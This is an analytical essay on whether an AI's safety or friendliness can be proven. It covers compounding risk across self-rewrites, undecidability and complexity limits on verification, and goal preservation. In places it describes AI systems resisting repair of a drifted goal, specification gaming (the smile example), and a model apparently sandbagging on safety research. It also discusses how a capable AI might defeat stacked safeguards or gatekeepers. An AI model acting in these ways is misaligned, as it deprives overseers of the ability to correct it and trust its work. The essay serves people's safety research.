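Fox and Sotala accepted that the theoretical bet could still be right if the first AGI was certain to improve itself explosively soon after its creation. But they doubted anyone could be certain of this, and joked that an intuitive estimate of "99%" really means "70%". They recommended working on theory and stopgap measures at the same time.

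Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had seen many safety ideas whose inventors gave them a 40% chance of working, and that he knew the real chance was zero. He worried that if each rewrite has an independent chance of warping the system's goal, the goal will almost certainly go wrong over a billion rewrites. He thought people content with a 40% chance would never study the problem closely enough to notice this. If he was right, the second 0.40 in Fox and Sotala's calculation should be close to zero, and the theoretical project comes out ahead, with 0.10 against almost zero.

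### The arithmetic of a billion rewrites

Suppose that each rewrite has a chance p of damaging the system's goal, regardless of what happened at earlier rewrites, and that nobody ever repairs the damage. The goal survives n rewrites with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ.

| Chance of damage per rewrite | After 20 rewrites | After 1 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | practically zero | practically zero |
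| 1 in 1 million | 99.998% | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1 billion | over 99.999% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | over 99.999% | 99.999% | 99% |

An error rate of one in a million rewrites would be excellent for most engineering, but at that rate the chance of surviving a billion rewrites is about 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵. A 99% chance of surviving them requires the probability of an error per rewrite, p, to be about 10⁻¹¹. On Fox and Sotala's figures, the imperfect methods are the better choice only if the system they produce has more than a 25% chance of staying safe, since 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. That requires p to be below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ over a billion rewrites.

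Testing could hardly establish such a low rate. To be 95% confident that p is no higher than 10⁻¹¹, testers would have to watch about 300 billion rewrites without seeing a failure. At one rewrite per second, this would take 9,500 years.

Even that calculation assumes the rewrites in the test are a fair sample of the later ones. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser argued about this in October 2013 with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said he would trust a thousand successful trials to predict the next one if all of them were drawn independently from the same distribution. But he did not think a superintelligent system's behaviour would come from the distribution its programmers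 had tested.

Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that makes people happy because this is the only way it can make them smile. It behaves well 10,000 times in a row, then becomes powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly and stops making anyone happy. Its goal was smiles all along, but the tests could not reveal this because smiles and happiness had always gone together. Steinhardt and Amodei found the example strange. Steinhardt argued that the world changes all the time, so a system that coped this badly with change would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the AI had not failed by its own standard, since it had understood the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI.

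### Why a long proof can be as reliable as a short one

In 2005 Yudkowsky remarked that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, which explains how he hoped to stop small chances of error from compounding. A person checking an argument by hand may overlook an error on any line. If the chance of that is one in 10,000 per line, a ten-line argument has a 99.9% chance of containing no overlooked errors, but a 10,000-line argument has only a 37% chance.

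A proof checker applies the same few rules to every line, and each rule produces only true conclusions from true premises. If the axioms are true and the checker works, then every line is true. The result can still be wrong because of a false axiom, an unsound rule or a bug in the checker, but a longer proof adds no new risks of this kind. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) made the same claim for a proof of ten billion steps, on the condition that the axioms are consistent. That condition is slightly too weak, because a consistent set of axioms can include a false one.

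To apply this to rewrites, suppose that the van planner accepts a new version of itself only with a checked proof that the new version ranks routes by travel time and will require the same kind of proof for its own successor. The original version meets both conditions, and whenever one version meets them, the next does too, so all later versions meet them. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms or the checker are faulty, that 1% applies once to the whole series, not a billion times. The planner would also need to prove such things about a successor that reasons the same way it does, which is difficult because of the Löbian obstacle, a limit on a formal theory's ability to prove that whatever it proves is true.

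Hardware is a separate problem, since a stray particle can flip a bit during any rewrite. Yudkowsky's message *Technical definitions of FAI* (2005) proposed calculating the probability of such errors and requiring that no single flipped bit could destroy the system. For example, three processors could run the same calculation and take the majority result. If each errs independently with probability 10⁻⁶ per rewrite, the probability that at least two err in the same rewrite is about 3 × 10⁻¹², and the system has a 99.7% chance of surviving a billion rewrites. This works because bit flips strike the processors independently, but it doesn't protect against a mistake in the program, which all three would make together.

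Yudkowsky wanted the most rigour for the parts of an AI that choose actions and control rewrites, but he did not think every part needed a proof. In the conversation that Open Philanthropy published, he was happy to include a vision system that had learned statistically to recognise objects, as long as it only supplied information and did not make decisions. He expected the system to handle the outside world with probabilities rather than theorems.

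Michael Wilson, an AI developer, described a hybrid theory on an AGI mailing list, in which proofs narrow down what a system can do and a probability calculation then shows that it is likely to stay friendly. He regarded this as a fallback if a full proof turned out to be impossibly difficult. His main worry was again that any serious uncertainty would compound as the system rewrote itself.

### When small risks do not add up to doom

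The formula (1 − p)ⁿ holds only if the risk is constant, failures are independent and nothing is repaired. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a system without a proof might survive a billion rewrites.

Suppose first that the risk changes, and call the chance of damage at rewrite number k pₖ. The goal survives every rewrite with probability

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)… ≥ 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …).

If the first rewrite has a 1% risk of losing the system's goal and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the risks add up to 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%, so the goal has at least a 98% chance of surviving for ever. This works only if the risks shrink fast enough. If the risk at rewrite k is 1% divided by k, the sum grows without limit and the system eventually loses its goal, although the goal still has about an 81% chance of surviving a billion rewrites.

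A system might reduce its risks like this if it used its growing abilities to check each successor more carefully, but its designers would have to give it a reason to do so. If it accepted a constant risk of 10⁻¹⁰ per rewrite, it would have a 90% chance of surviving a billion rewrites but less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 100 billion.

Failures may also be correlated. Suppose a design has a 60% chance of being sound and never damaging its goal, and a 40% chance of containing a flaw that damages the goal once in 1,000 rewrites on average. The chance of damage at the first rewrite is then 0.04%. If each rewrite carried that risk independently, the goal would have almost no chance of surviving a billion rewrites. But its chance is actually 60%, the chance that the design is sound. After 10,000 rewrites without damage, the probability of the flaw falls from 40% to about one in 33,000, provided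 that somebody would have noticed any damage.

Yudkowsky's wording allowed for this, since he spoke of failures that are independent *given* the design. In effect, he was claiming that nearly all designs without something like proof contain the flaw. That is a claim about how AI systems work, and the arithmetic cannot establish it.

Statistical methods might also limit the total risk. Suppose a score between 0 and 1 measures how well the system is keeping its goal, where 0 means that the goal is lost for good. If, before each rewrite, the expected new score is at least as high as the current one, the score is what mathematicians call a submartingale, and its expected value never falls below its starting value. Because no score is above 1, the probability that the score is still above 0 is at least the expected score. So a system that starts at 0.95 has at least a 95% chance of never losing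 its goal, even if every rewrite carries some risk. Finding such a score for an AI and ensuring that the condition holds is difficult, perhaps no easier than finding a proof.

Repair is the most practical of these escapes. If outsiders detect and reverse a share r of the damage before it does any harm, the risk per rewrite falls from p to p(1 − r). With p at one in a million, a billion rewrites cause about 1,000 cases of damage, so for a 99% chance that the goal survives, outsiders must repair all but about one case in 100,000. Even an excellent safeguard might miss more than that, but several mediocre ones could be enough in combination. Three independent safeguards that each miss 2% of cases would together miss 0.02³, or eight in a million, giving the goal a 99.2% chance of survival.

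Commenters on Fox and Sotala's essay argued about this. One defended "defence in depth", or stacking many fallible safeguards, arguing that beating two safeguards is harder than beating one. Another expected an AI much smarter than people to find a single weakness that defeated every safeguard at once. Neither gave numbers, but the second commenter's point matters even in a much weaker form. If just one case of damage in 1,000 gets past all three safeguards because of a shared weakness, the chance of surviving a billion rewrites drops from 99.2% to about 36%.

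### Goertzel's objection

Goertzel, who led OpenCog, had challenged the whole line of argument before the 2013 exchange. He had once held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, which helped fund OpenCog in 2008. In October 2010, he complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) that he had never seen a clear logical argument that building an AGI without a proof of safety would probably wipe out humanity.

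Goertzel therefore put the argument together himself. In the full essay, which the technology think tank IEET republished, he listed four claims: a random mind would probably not be friendly, human values are fragile, an AGI is fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly, and this would probably end badly unless the design was provably friendly. He found the first claim plausible. He doubted that human values are fragile, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He accepted that an AGI might improve itself explosively, but only after it had very obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that level to be gradual. He had no strong view on how an explosion would turn out, and wrote that pointing out a scary possibility is very different from having an argument that it is likely.

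He proposed building early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics along with their thinking. People could then use a tested theory to decide whether to build something more powerful or stop.

Yudkowsky's arithmetic is a partial answer to Goertzel, because it describes how a system that begins with good goals could end up with bad ones. But the argument works only if the risk at each rewrite is high enough, the system is rewritten a great many times, and few of the errors are repaired. Yudkowsky did not show that all three conditions would hold, so Goertzel was right that the argument had gaps. Goertzel had not shown that unproven systems would be safe either, and his own plan relied on people noticing and fixing problems in early systems.

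Defenders of proof reply that repair stops working once a system can resist it. Suppose the van planner has drifted from ranking routes by travel time to ranking them by length. Restoring the old criterion would make its future routes worse by the new one. An ordinary planner can't prevent the repair, but a planner able to foresee and prevent it would have a reason to do so.

The system also can't be relied on to repair itself. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that when an AI has false beliefs, "reality bites back". An AI that expects things to fall upwards makes bad predictions, which its sound parts can detect. If a tenth of its goal is wrong, it can still predict everything correctly, so the other nine-tenths cannot detect the error. Steinhardt made the related point that a system cannot learn values from facts about the world unless someone ties those values to something that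 gives feedback.

People can give that feedback as long as they can judge what a system does, and modern training depends on this. Anthropic's work on blackmail shows that this feedback can be effective. The smile example shows where it fails, because people can approve of the results for the wrong reasons.

Yudkowsky saw some use for alarms that detect a bad plan and halt the system, but only as a fallback. He thought if an alarm went off, the builders should abandon their whole approach, and that correcting the problem and then declaring the AI back on track would be suicidal. He also noted that an alarm would survive the system's own rewrites only if the system's goal gave it a reason to prefer being stopped and examined, and nobody knew how to specify such a goal.

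This reply is stronger when the system is less capable and people inspect it more often. Developers today can withhold a model, test it and retrain it, and the model cannot stop them. If they inspect a system after every rewrite and there are only 20 rewrites, a 1% risk each time leaves an 82% chance that nothing goes wrong, even without repairs. At the same risk per rewrite, a system that rewrote itself a million times between inspections would almost certainly go wrong. A system can also change a lot between inspections, as GPT-6 Astra's tendency to underperform on safety research grew from almost nothing during a single stage of training.

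### How the two sides have moved

MIRI, the Singularity Institute's successor, no longer puts most of its effort into technical research. It began to concentrate on the mathematical foundations of AI agents in 2013 and moved to a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the newer programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. By its 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) considered it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and gave priority to policy and public communication, to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. The public reaction to ChatGPT and to Yudkowsky's warnings had made such an agreement look a little less unlikely.

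Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed with the change and added a note to the update arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run. A commenter objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, too few to show that it was hopeless. When a forum user called Roko asked what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications team answered that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

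MIRI had therefore come to agree with its critics that a technical solution was unlikely to arrive in time. Two of those critics, Fox and Sotala, had wanted people to make imperfect systems safer because somebody was going to build them anyway, whereas MIRI wanted governments to stop anyone from building them. Yudkowsky and Soares came to believe that humans should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter.

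The two men published their case in 2025 as a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That November, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu responded with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objecting mainly that the book offered too little evidence. Goertzel had made a similar objection in 2010 and repeated it in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He argued that nobody will pick an AGI at random from all possible minds, because its builders will start it off with some version of human values. He added that developers can already influence the behaviour of language models through training, which is some evidence that AI systems can learn values. He thought that nothing could guarantee a good outcome.

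Goertzel's position has a weak point, which he acknowledged in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira. He expects a human-level AGI to revise its own code and improve very quickly, so he cannot count on people having time to inspect every version. He would like to believe that a superintelligence would probably become compassionate even if it started out "kind of nasty". If so, it would correct itself without outside help and undo the damage that Yudkowsky expected to accumulate. But Shapira records in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that Goertzel has tried to convince himself of this and has not quite managed it. Goertzel also considered it worth debating whether an AGI that starts with human-like values would keep them.

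## Do undecidability and complexity results rule out proof?

Most of the theorems that limit what anyone can verify about programs concern procedures that must give a correct verdict on every program. The builders of a friendly AI have to verify only one program, and they can choose which one.

### Rice's theorem and the problem of harm

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop running. To see why, suppose that a program D could do this. Someone could then write a program G that takes any program as its input and uses D to find out whether that program stops when it runs on its own code. G runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When G runs on its own code, it therefore stops exactly when D's answer is that it doesn't. So D is wrong about G, and no such D can exist.

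Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to almost any question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it and others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as being shorter than 100 lines.

The proof shows how a checker for the property could be used to solve Turing's problem. Suppose that a checker could determine, for any program, whether it would ever route a van past a school at closing time. For any program X and input W, we could write a new program that first runs X on W without producing output, and then routes a van past a school at closing time. The new program is unsafe if X stops on W and safe otherwise, so we could use the checker to find out whether X stops on W. For other properties,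 the second step has to change. If a program that runs for ever without doing anything has the property, the second step should imitate a program that lacks it, and vice versa.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applied this proof to harm. It appeared in a journal in 2021, and many press reports took it to mean that nobody could make a superintelligent AI safe. The paper assumes the best case, in which people have defined harm precisely. It then describes a program that runs an arbitrary machine on an arbitrary input and, if the machine stops, harms humans. A procedure that could always recognise harmful programs would reveal whether the machine stops, so no such procedure exists.

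Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent system can simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, can contain any program's input. They acknowledge that engineers verify some software, such as train-scheduling systems, by restricting the programs and inputs. But they consider such restrictions unworkable for a machine meant to deal with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

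### Choosing a program together with its proof

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge points out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure for judging arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem.

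Here is a particular program, for a van that starts with F litres of fuel.

1. Get a suggestion for the next trip.
2. If the trip needs more fuel than the van has left, stop for good.
3. Otherwise drive the trip, subtract the fuel it used, and go back to step 1.

If the fuel estimates are right, the van never runs dry on the road. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program goes round the loop. Here the invariant is that the fuel left is not below zero. It is true at the start. If it is true before a trip, it is true afterwards, because the van drives only when the trip needs no more fuel than is left. So it is true after any number of trips.

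The proof doesn't depend on where the suggestions come from, whether that is a fixed list or a program too complicated for anyone to predict. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it will ever suggest a trip that is too long, but the loop would reject that trip anyway.

The assumption that a superintelligence can run any program therefore doesn't settle whether it is safe. Running a program is harmless if nothing the program does can affect the world unchecked. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues also relies on this, treating the simulated machine as harmless because it is isolated from the outside world. CSER made the related point that people could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people pick the ones that help with what they are doing.

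Alfonseca and colleagues also compared superintelligence to much simpler machines that people had failed to understand. The "busy beaver" problem is to find the most symbols a simple machine of a given size can write before it stops. No algorithm can solve it for every size, and when their paper appeared, about 40 machines with only five states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case, including those machines, with a machine-checked proof, even though the general problem remains undecidable.

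Yudkowsky also distinguished between building a safe system and judging one built by somebody else. He intended his methods for a system that was built by trusted people and started out fairly stupid. He thought they would not work on a finished AI handed over by a hostile superintelligence, because verifying it would require considerably stronger proof techniques. A hostile party could supply a proof with the AI, and a proof checker could check it as well as any other proof, but people would still have to make sure the theorem meant what they thought it meant.

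### What a gatekeeper misses

Builders who insist on a proof have to reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, investigated how many. In this setting, an AI assistant submits programs and a gatekeeper decides which of them may run, using a finite set of rules. Every verdict needs a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. The assistant can write any program, with no limit on time or memory, and the rules concern only what an observer can see the program do. The answer depends on the requirement:

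| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program performs a forbidden action, a record of its run up to that point proves it, but no record of a run so far can show that the program will never perform one later. Nor can such a record settle whether a program will answer every request, because an unanswered request might still get an answer and there are always more requests to come. Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm every program that meets a requirement only if each of those programs meets it by producing a finite record of visible events that nothing later can undo. A requirement to publish a signed statement before acting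 is of this kind.

Any set of rules that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe program only slightly longer than the rules. This program searches for evidence that the rules approve it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If the rules approved the program, it would be unsafe, so they cannot approve it. Its search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe.

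Other programs that the gatekeeper cannot approve look ordinary. One checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote the paper.

A builder can usually do without programs like these. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can do its job if there is a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. Proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof, provides such a list. The theorem does not establish whether the list contains any program capable enough to be useful, which is the question that matters for friendly AI.

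Hard cases also seem to be rare among programs not designed to be hard. In a simulation with 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, about 1.6% were unsafe. Eight-step tests missed 30% of the unsafe programs at the greatest length, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none. This is only mildly reassuring, because a capable AI that wanted to get past a gatekeeper would not write random programs.

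### Safe, trusted and general

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, by Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan, also uses a program that defeats its own checker to prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe, and it is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

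In the simplest version, the system always answers and gives the same answer each time. The proof uses a program that runs the system on the program's own code. If the system answers that the program always stops, the program runs forever. Otherwise it stops at once. A safe system can't answer that the program always stops, because giving that answer would make it false. So the program does stop, and a human who trusts the system can prove this in a few lines, even though the system failed to solve the problem.

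The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes run forever, and the paper gives similar results for planning and for finding paths through networks. Another version requires approximately correct probabilities instead of definite answers.

By this definition, a system that fails once is not an AGI, even if it is better than people at everything else. The failure comes from a program built around the system's own answer, and a person would have the same difficulty with a program that could predict their answer and do the opposite. Panigrahy and Sharan say their result does not rule out looser versions of safety, trust and AGI that could be good enough in practice. Their definition of safety also does not cover goals, and a system that answered "don't know" about this program could still be friendly.

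### When the system rewrites itself

Gumbau Mezquita considers both fixed systems and systems that rewrite themselves. For fixed systems, the theorems of Rice and Gödel mean that any sound method will miss some safe systems if it must handle unlimited inputs. For self-modification, Gumbau Mezquita imagines a rule that computes a successor for any program, and asks whether an algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the successor has the same status, safe or unsafe.

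No algorithm can, under the following conditions:

- What the successor does depends only on what the original does, and not on how its code is written.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Under these conditions, keeping the same safety status is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies.

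The last condition excludes the design Yudkowsky had in mind, because a system that accepts a rewrite only with a proof of safety never turns from safe to unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted rewrites can avoid the theorem, but that the system then loses some ability to improve. The Löbian obstacle may make that loss large.

The paper also concludes that even if we know a program is safe, no algorithm can tell whether its successor will be. This stronger conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and its successor answers at most the input 0. No successor is safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The undecidable question in this example is whether the original program is safe.

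The stronger conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers input 0, and its successor answers input 0 if and only if the original answers input 1. Then predicting whether a safe program's successor is safe means predicting whether the original will ever answer input 1, which is Turing's problem. So an unrestricted rule for rewriting can make prediction impossible, but the paper's conditions don't guarantee it.

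Gumbau Mezquita next argues that a second AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first. A weaker supervisor would miss part of the system's behaviour. One strong enough to understand all of it would be just as hard to verify, and so would a third AI supervising the second. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that a weaker supervisor can judge a system only by its behaviour on a limited set of inputs. For any such supervisor, some system behaves well on those inputs and badly on all the others. But a proof can cover untested inputs. The fuel invariant holds for any number of trips, and a small proof checker can verify a proof about a much larger program.

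A more practical warning in the paper is that checking takes time. If a new version starts work before the check is complete, it acts without a certificate. The obvious remedy is to make it wait, which adds a delay to every rewrite.

### Systems that always stop

Another way around Rice's theorem is to use only systems that are certain to stop. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) recommend building AI from a finite stock of parts with proven properties, and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. They assume people have already written a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable.

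An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always stops. If its input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and in principle someone could run the network on each and have the judge check the output. For an input of 1,000 bits, that would take about 10³⁰¹ runs. The judge needs much less computation if it checks each output as it appears and replaces a bad one with a harmless default. The fuel loop does much the same when it rejects a trip.

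Even if a program always stops, its safety can be undecidable when its inputs can be of any length. For example, a program could take a number n, run X on W for n steps, and do something harmful if X has stopped by then. This program stops on every input, but it is safe only if X never stops on W, which no algorithm can decide in general. Checking every input works for the networks that Melo and colleagues describe because those networks have inputs of a fixed size.

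AI agents raise a further problem because they call a network repeatedly, and an agent might never stop even though each call does. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest keeping the number of final states small, perhaps around 32, so that human specialists can examine each one.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that exhaustive checking works for one finite system at a time, but a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of infinitely many finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can even list all the logical statements that are true of every finite structure. For any machine, one can write a statement that is true only of finite structures that record the machine's run from start to stop. If the machine never stops, no such structure exists, so the statement's negation is true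 of every finite structure. An algorithm that listed all such truths would therefore eventually identify every machine that never stops. We can identify the others by running them, so the algorithm would solve Turing's problem.

Even one finite system can be too large to check. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions, more than any computer could go through. Gumbau Mezquita adds that for specifications in a sufficiently rich logical language, checking a fixed finite system is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. If some of those problems have no fast solution, as is usually assumed, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for all such specifications.

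This reply shows that finiteness alone does not make verification automatic. It is a much weaker objection to the main proposal, which is to build systems out of proven parts, because a builder can prove one statement about infinitely many finite systems without a method for deciding all such statements. The fuel invariant, for example, holds for a tank of any size.

### Trained systems

A programmer can write the fuel loop and its proof together, but training produces a network without any argument that it meets a specification. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a proof about a trained network, because the network is one particular program. But its builders have to look for the proof afterwards, much like people who have received a finished AI from a stranger.

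The filter approach still works however opaque the network is, because the proof is about the filter. A trained AI could suggest the trips in the fuel loop, and the van would still never run out of fuel. A time limit on each suggestion would also keep the loop from getting stuck. But someone has to be able to write the filter's test. Fuel is easy to measure, whereas a filter for friendliness would have to judge whether a plan is good for people. Melo and colleagues consider defining the judge the main difficulty in practice.

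If no such filter is available, people have to analyse the network itself. This is always possible in principle for a network of fixed size with inputs of fixed size, so the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

### How hard is it to check a network?

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) summarises several theorems about how much computation verification takes. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If we know which units are producing zero, the rest of the network is a linear formula and is easy to check. But a network with 300 such units can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of units that produce zero and units that don't.

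Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete if a violation is easy to confirm once found, but a method that always found violations quickly would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Yao found in 2025 that verifying strict safety requirements can be coNP-complete for sufficiently flexible AI policies. In such cases, a single counterexample can show that a policy is unsafe, but there may be no short proof that a safe policy is safe.

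Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, can be even harder to verify. In 2026 Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that checking simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique hard attention, which look up one position in the text at a time instead of blending information from many. In the worst case, any algorithm for this check needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Commercial models use a different kind of attention, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

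Agarwal, also in 2026, applied such arguments to alignment. Deciding whether a system meets an alignment requirement on all its inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, in which information passes once from input to output, and undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation. Agarwal also showed that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify a system with an unlimited range of inputs.

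The complexity results are about the worst case. They show that a checker that is always right must take an extremely long time on some networks, given the usual assumptions about which problems are hard. They don't show that most networks are hard to check, or that the particular network a builder wants to check is hard. The team that proved the result on ReLU networks also built a tool that verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. Großmann agrees that restricted systems may be easy to verify, and concludes only that there is little prospect of a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use.

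A checker can be fast on every network if it sometimes answers "don't know". Pérez-Acle proves something similar for programs with a time limit. One can always find out whether a program will do something forbidden within T steps by running it in isolation for T steps. But any checker that is always right must take about T steps on some program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes well within the limit, the program has time to make the prediction false.

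The results rule out a tool that a regulator could run on any AI and always get a quick, correct verdict. Builders who want a proof for their own system don't need such a tool. They can reject every network on which the checker runs out of time and keep looking for one that passes. An AI that deliberately produced hard cases would only get a rejection. But builders might end up rejecting every network capable enough to be useful.

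### Legg's theorem

Legg's theorem of 2006 seems to show that this danger is real. It concerns predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it. Legg asked what it would take for a predictor to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits.

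Predictors that can do this exist, but they have to be about as complex as the hardest sequences they learn. For any predictor, repeatedly running it and writing down the opposite of its guess produces a sequence whose every digit it gets wrong. The sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because the program that generates it needs only a few extra instructions. So a predictor much simpler than n bits will fail on some sequence with a complexity below n.

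Legg then proved that if n is large enough, no consistent formal system can prove of any particular predictor that it learns all these sequences. Suppose there were such a proof for a large n. A short program could go through all possible proofs in order until it found one, and then print the predictor. The program would need roughly log₂ n bits to specify n, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the formal system. If n is a million, log₂ n is only about 20. The predictor would therefore have a description much shorter than n bits, which is impossible because its complexity must be about n. Legg estimated that, for reasonable choices of formal system and computer, such proofs stop being possible when n is on the order of 1,000.

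However, the theorem is about predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences that take impractically long to compute. Legg showed that those sequences cause the difficulty. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose first n digits some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large, and Legg proved that it works. This predictor is far too slow to use, but its existence means that the theorem doesn't rule out proof for a system that predicts only sequences anyone could feasibly generate.

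The theorem is also about proving that a system is powerful, not that it is safe. In *on the possible futility of friendly ai research*, Artir used it to support the view that nobody will prove a superintelligence friendly. A commenter answered that researchers could take the system's power for granted and prove that if it is powerful, it is safe. The fuel loop proof is of this type, since it holds however clever the source of the suggestions is. Artir replied that the theorem was only an analogy, and that proving things about simple agents in simple games is far from proving that a full AGI is friendly.

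Legg once tried to prove that friendliness cannot be proved. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) lists a piece by Legg titled *Unprovability of Friendly AI*. According to Artir's post, Legg thought around 2006 that he had a sketch of such a proof, but it turned out not to be solid. As the commenter understood the sketch, its main idea was that proving an AI both powerful and safe would require proving that it is powerful, which Gödel's results prevent. If that is right, the sketch left out the option of assuming that the AI is powerful and proving only that it is safe.

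Legg made a more practical objection in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI.

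## Can a system prove that its successors will keep its values?

Builders who want a proof can choose a program that has one, but a system that rewrites itself has to make that choice again for every successor. It needs a reason to prefer successors that share its goal and a way to show that a particular successor does.

### Why an optimiser would keep its goals

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be reached if later versions of the system also work towards it. For example, a program that ranks van routes by travel time would predict slower deliveries from a successor that ranked them by length, so the change would be a mistake by the program's own standard.

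Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, an agent can replace its own utility function at any step. Suppose the planner's routes average 30 minutes, and it could rewrite itself to give every route a perfect score. The successor would have no reason to prefer one route to another, and its routes would average 50 minutes.

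| Agent | Whose scores count? | Who does it expect to choose the routes? | Response to the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The successor's | Makes no difference | Accepts, because every route will score perfectly |
| Ignorant | Its own | Its present self | Doesn't care, because it expects 30 minutes either way |
| Realistic | Its own | The successor | Refuses, because it expects 50 minutes instead of 30 |

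Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each kind of agent. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to make itself permanently satisfied. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will accept only rewrites that leave it choosing optimally by its original utility function. In the proof, a version that chooses optimally compares any proposed successor with staying as it is. A successor that would choose badly after even one possible observation has a lower expected utility, because the agent gives every observation some probability. The present version therefore rejects it, so the next version also chooses optimally, and the same argument applies to each version after that. The agent can still accept harmless changes, such as faster code.

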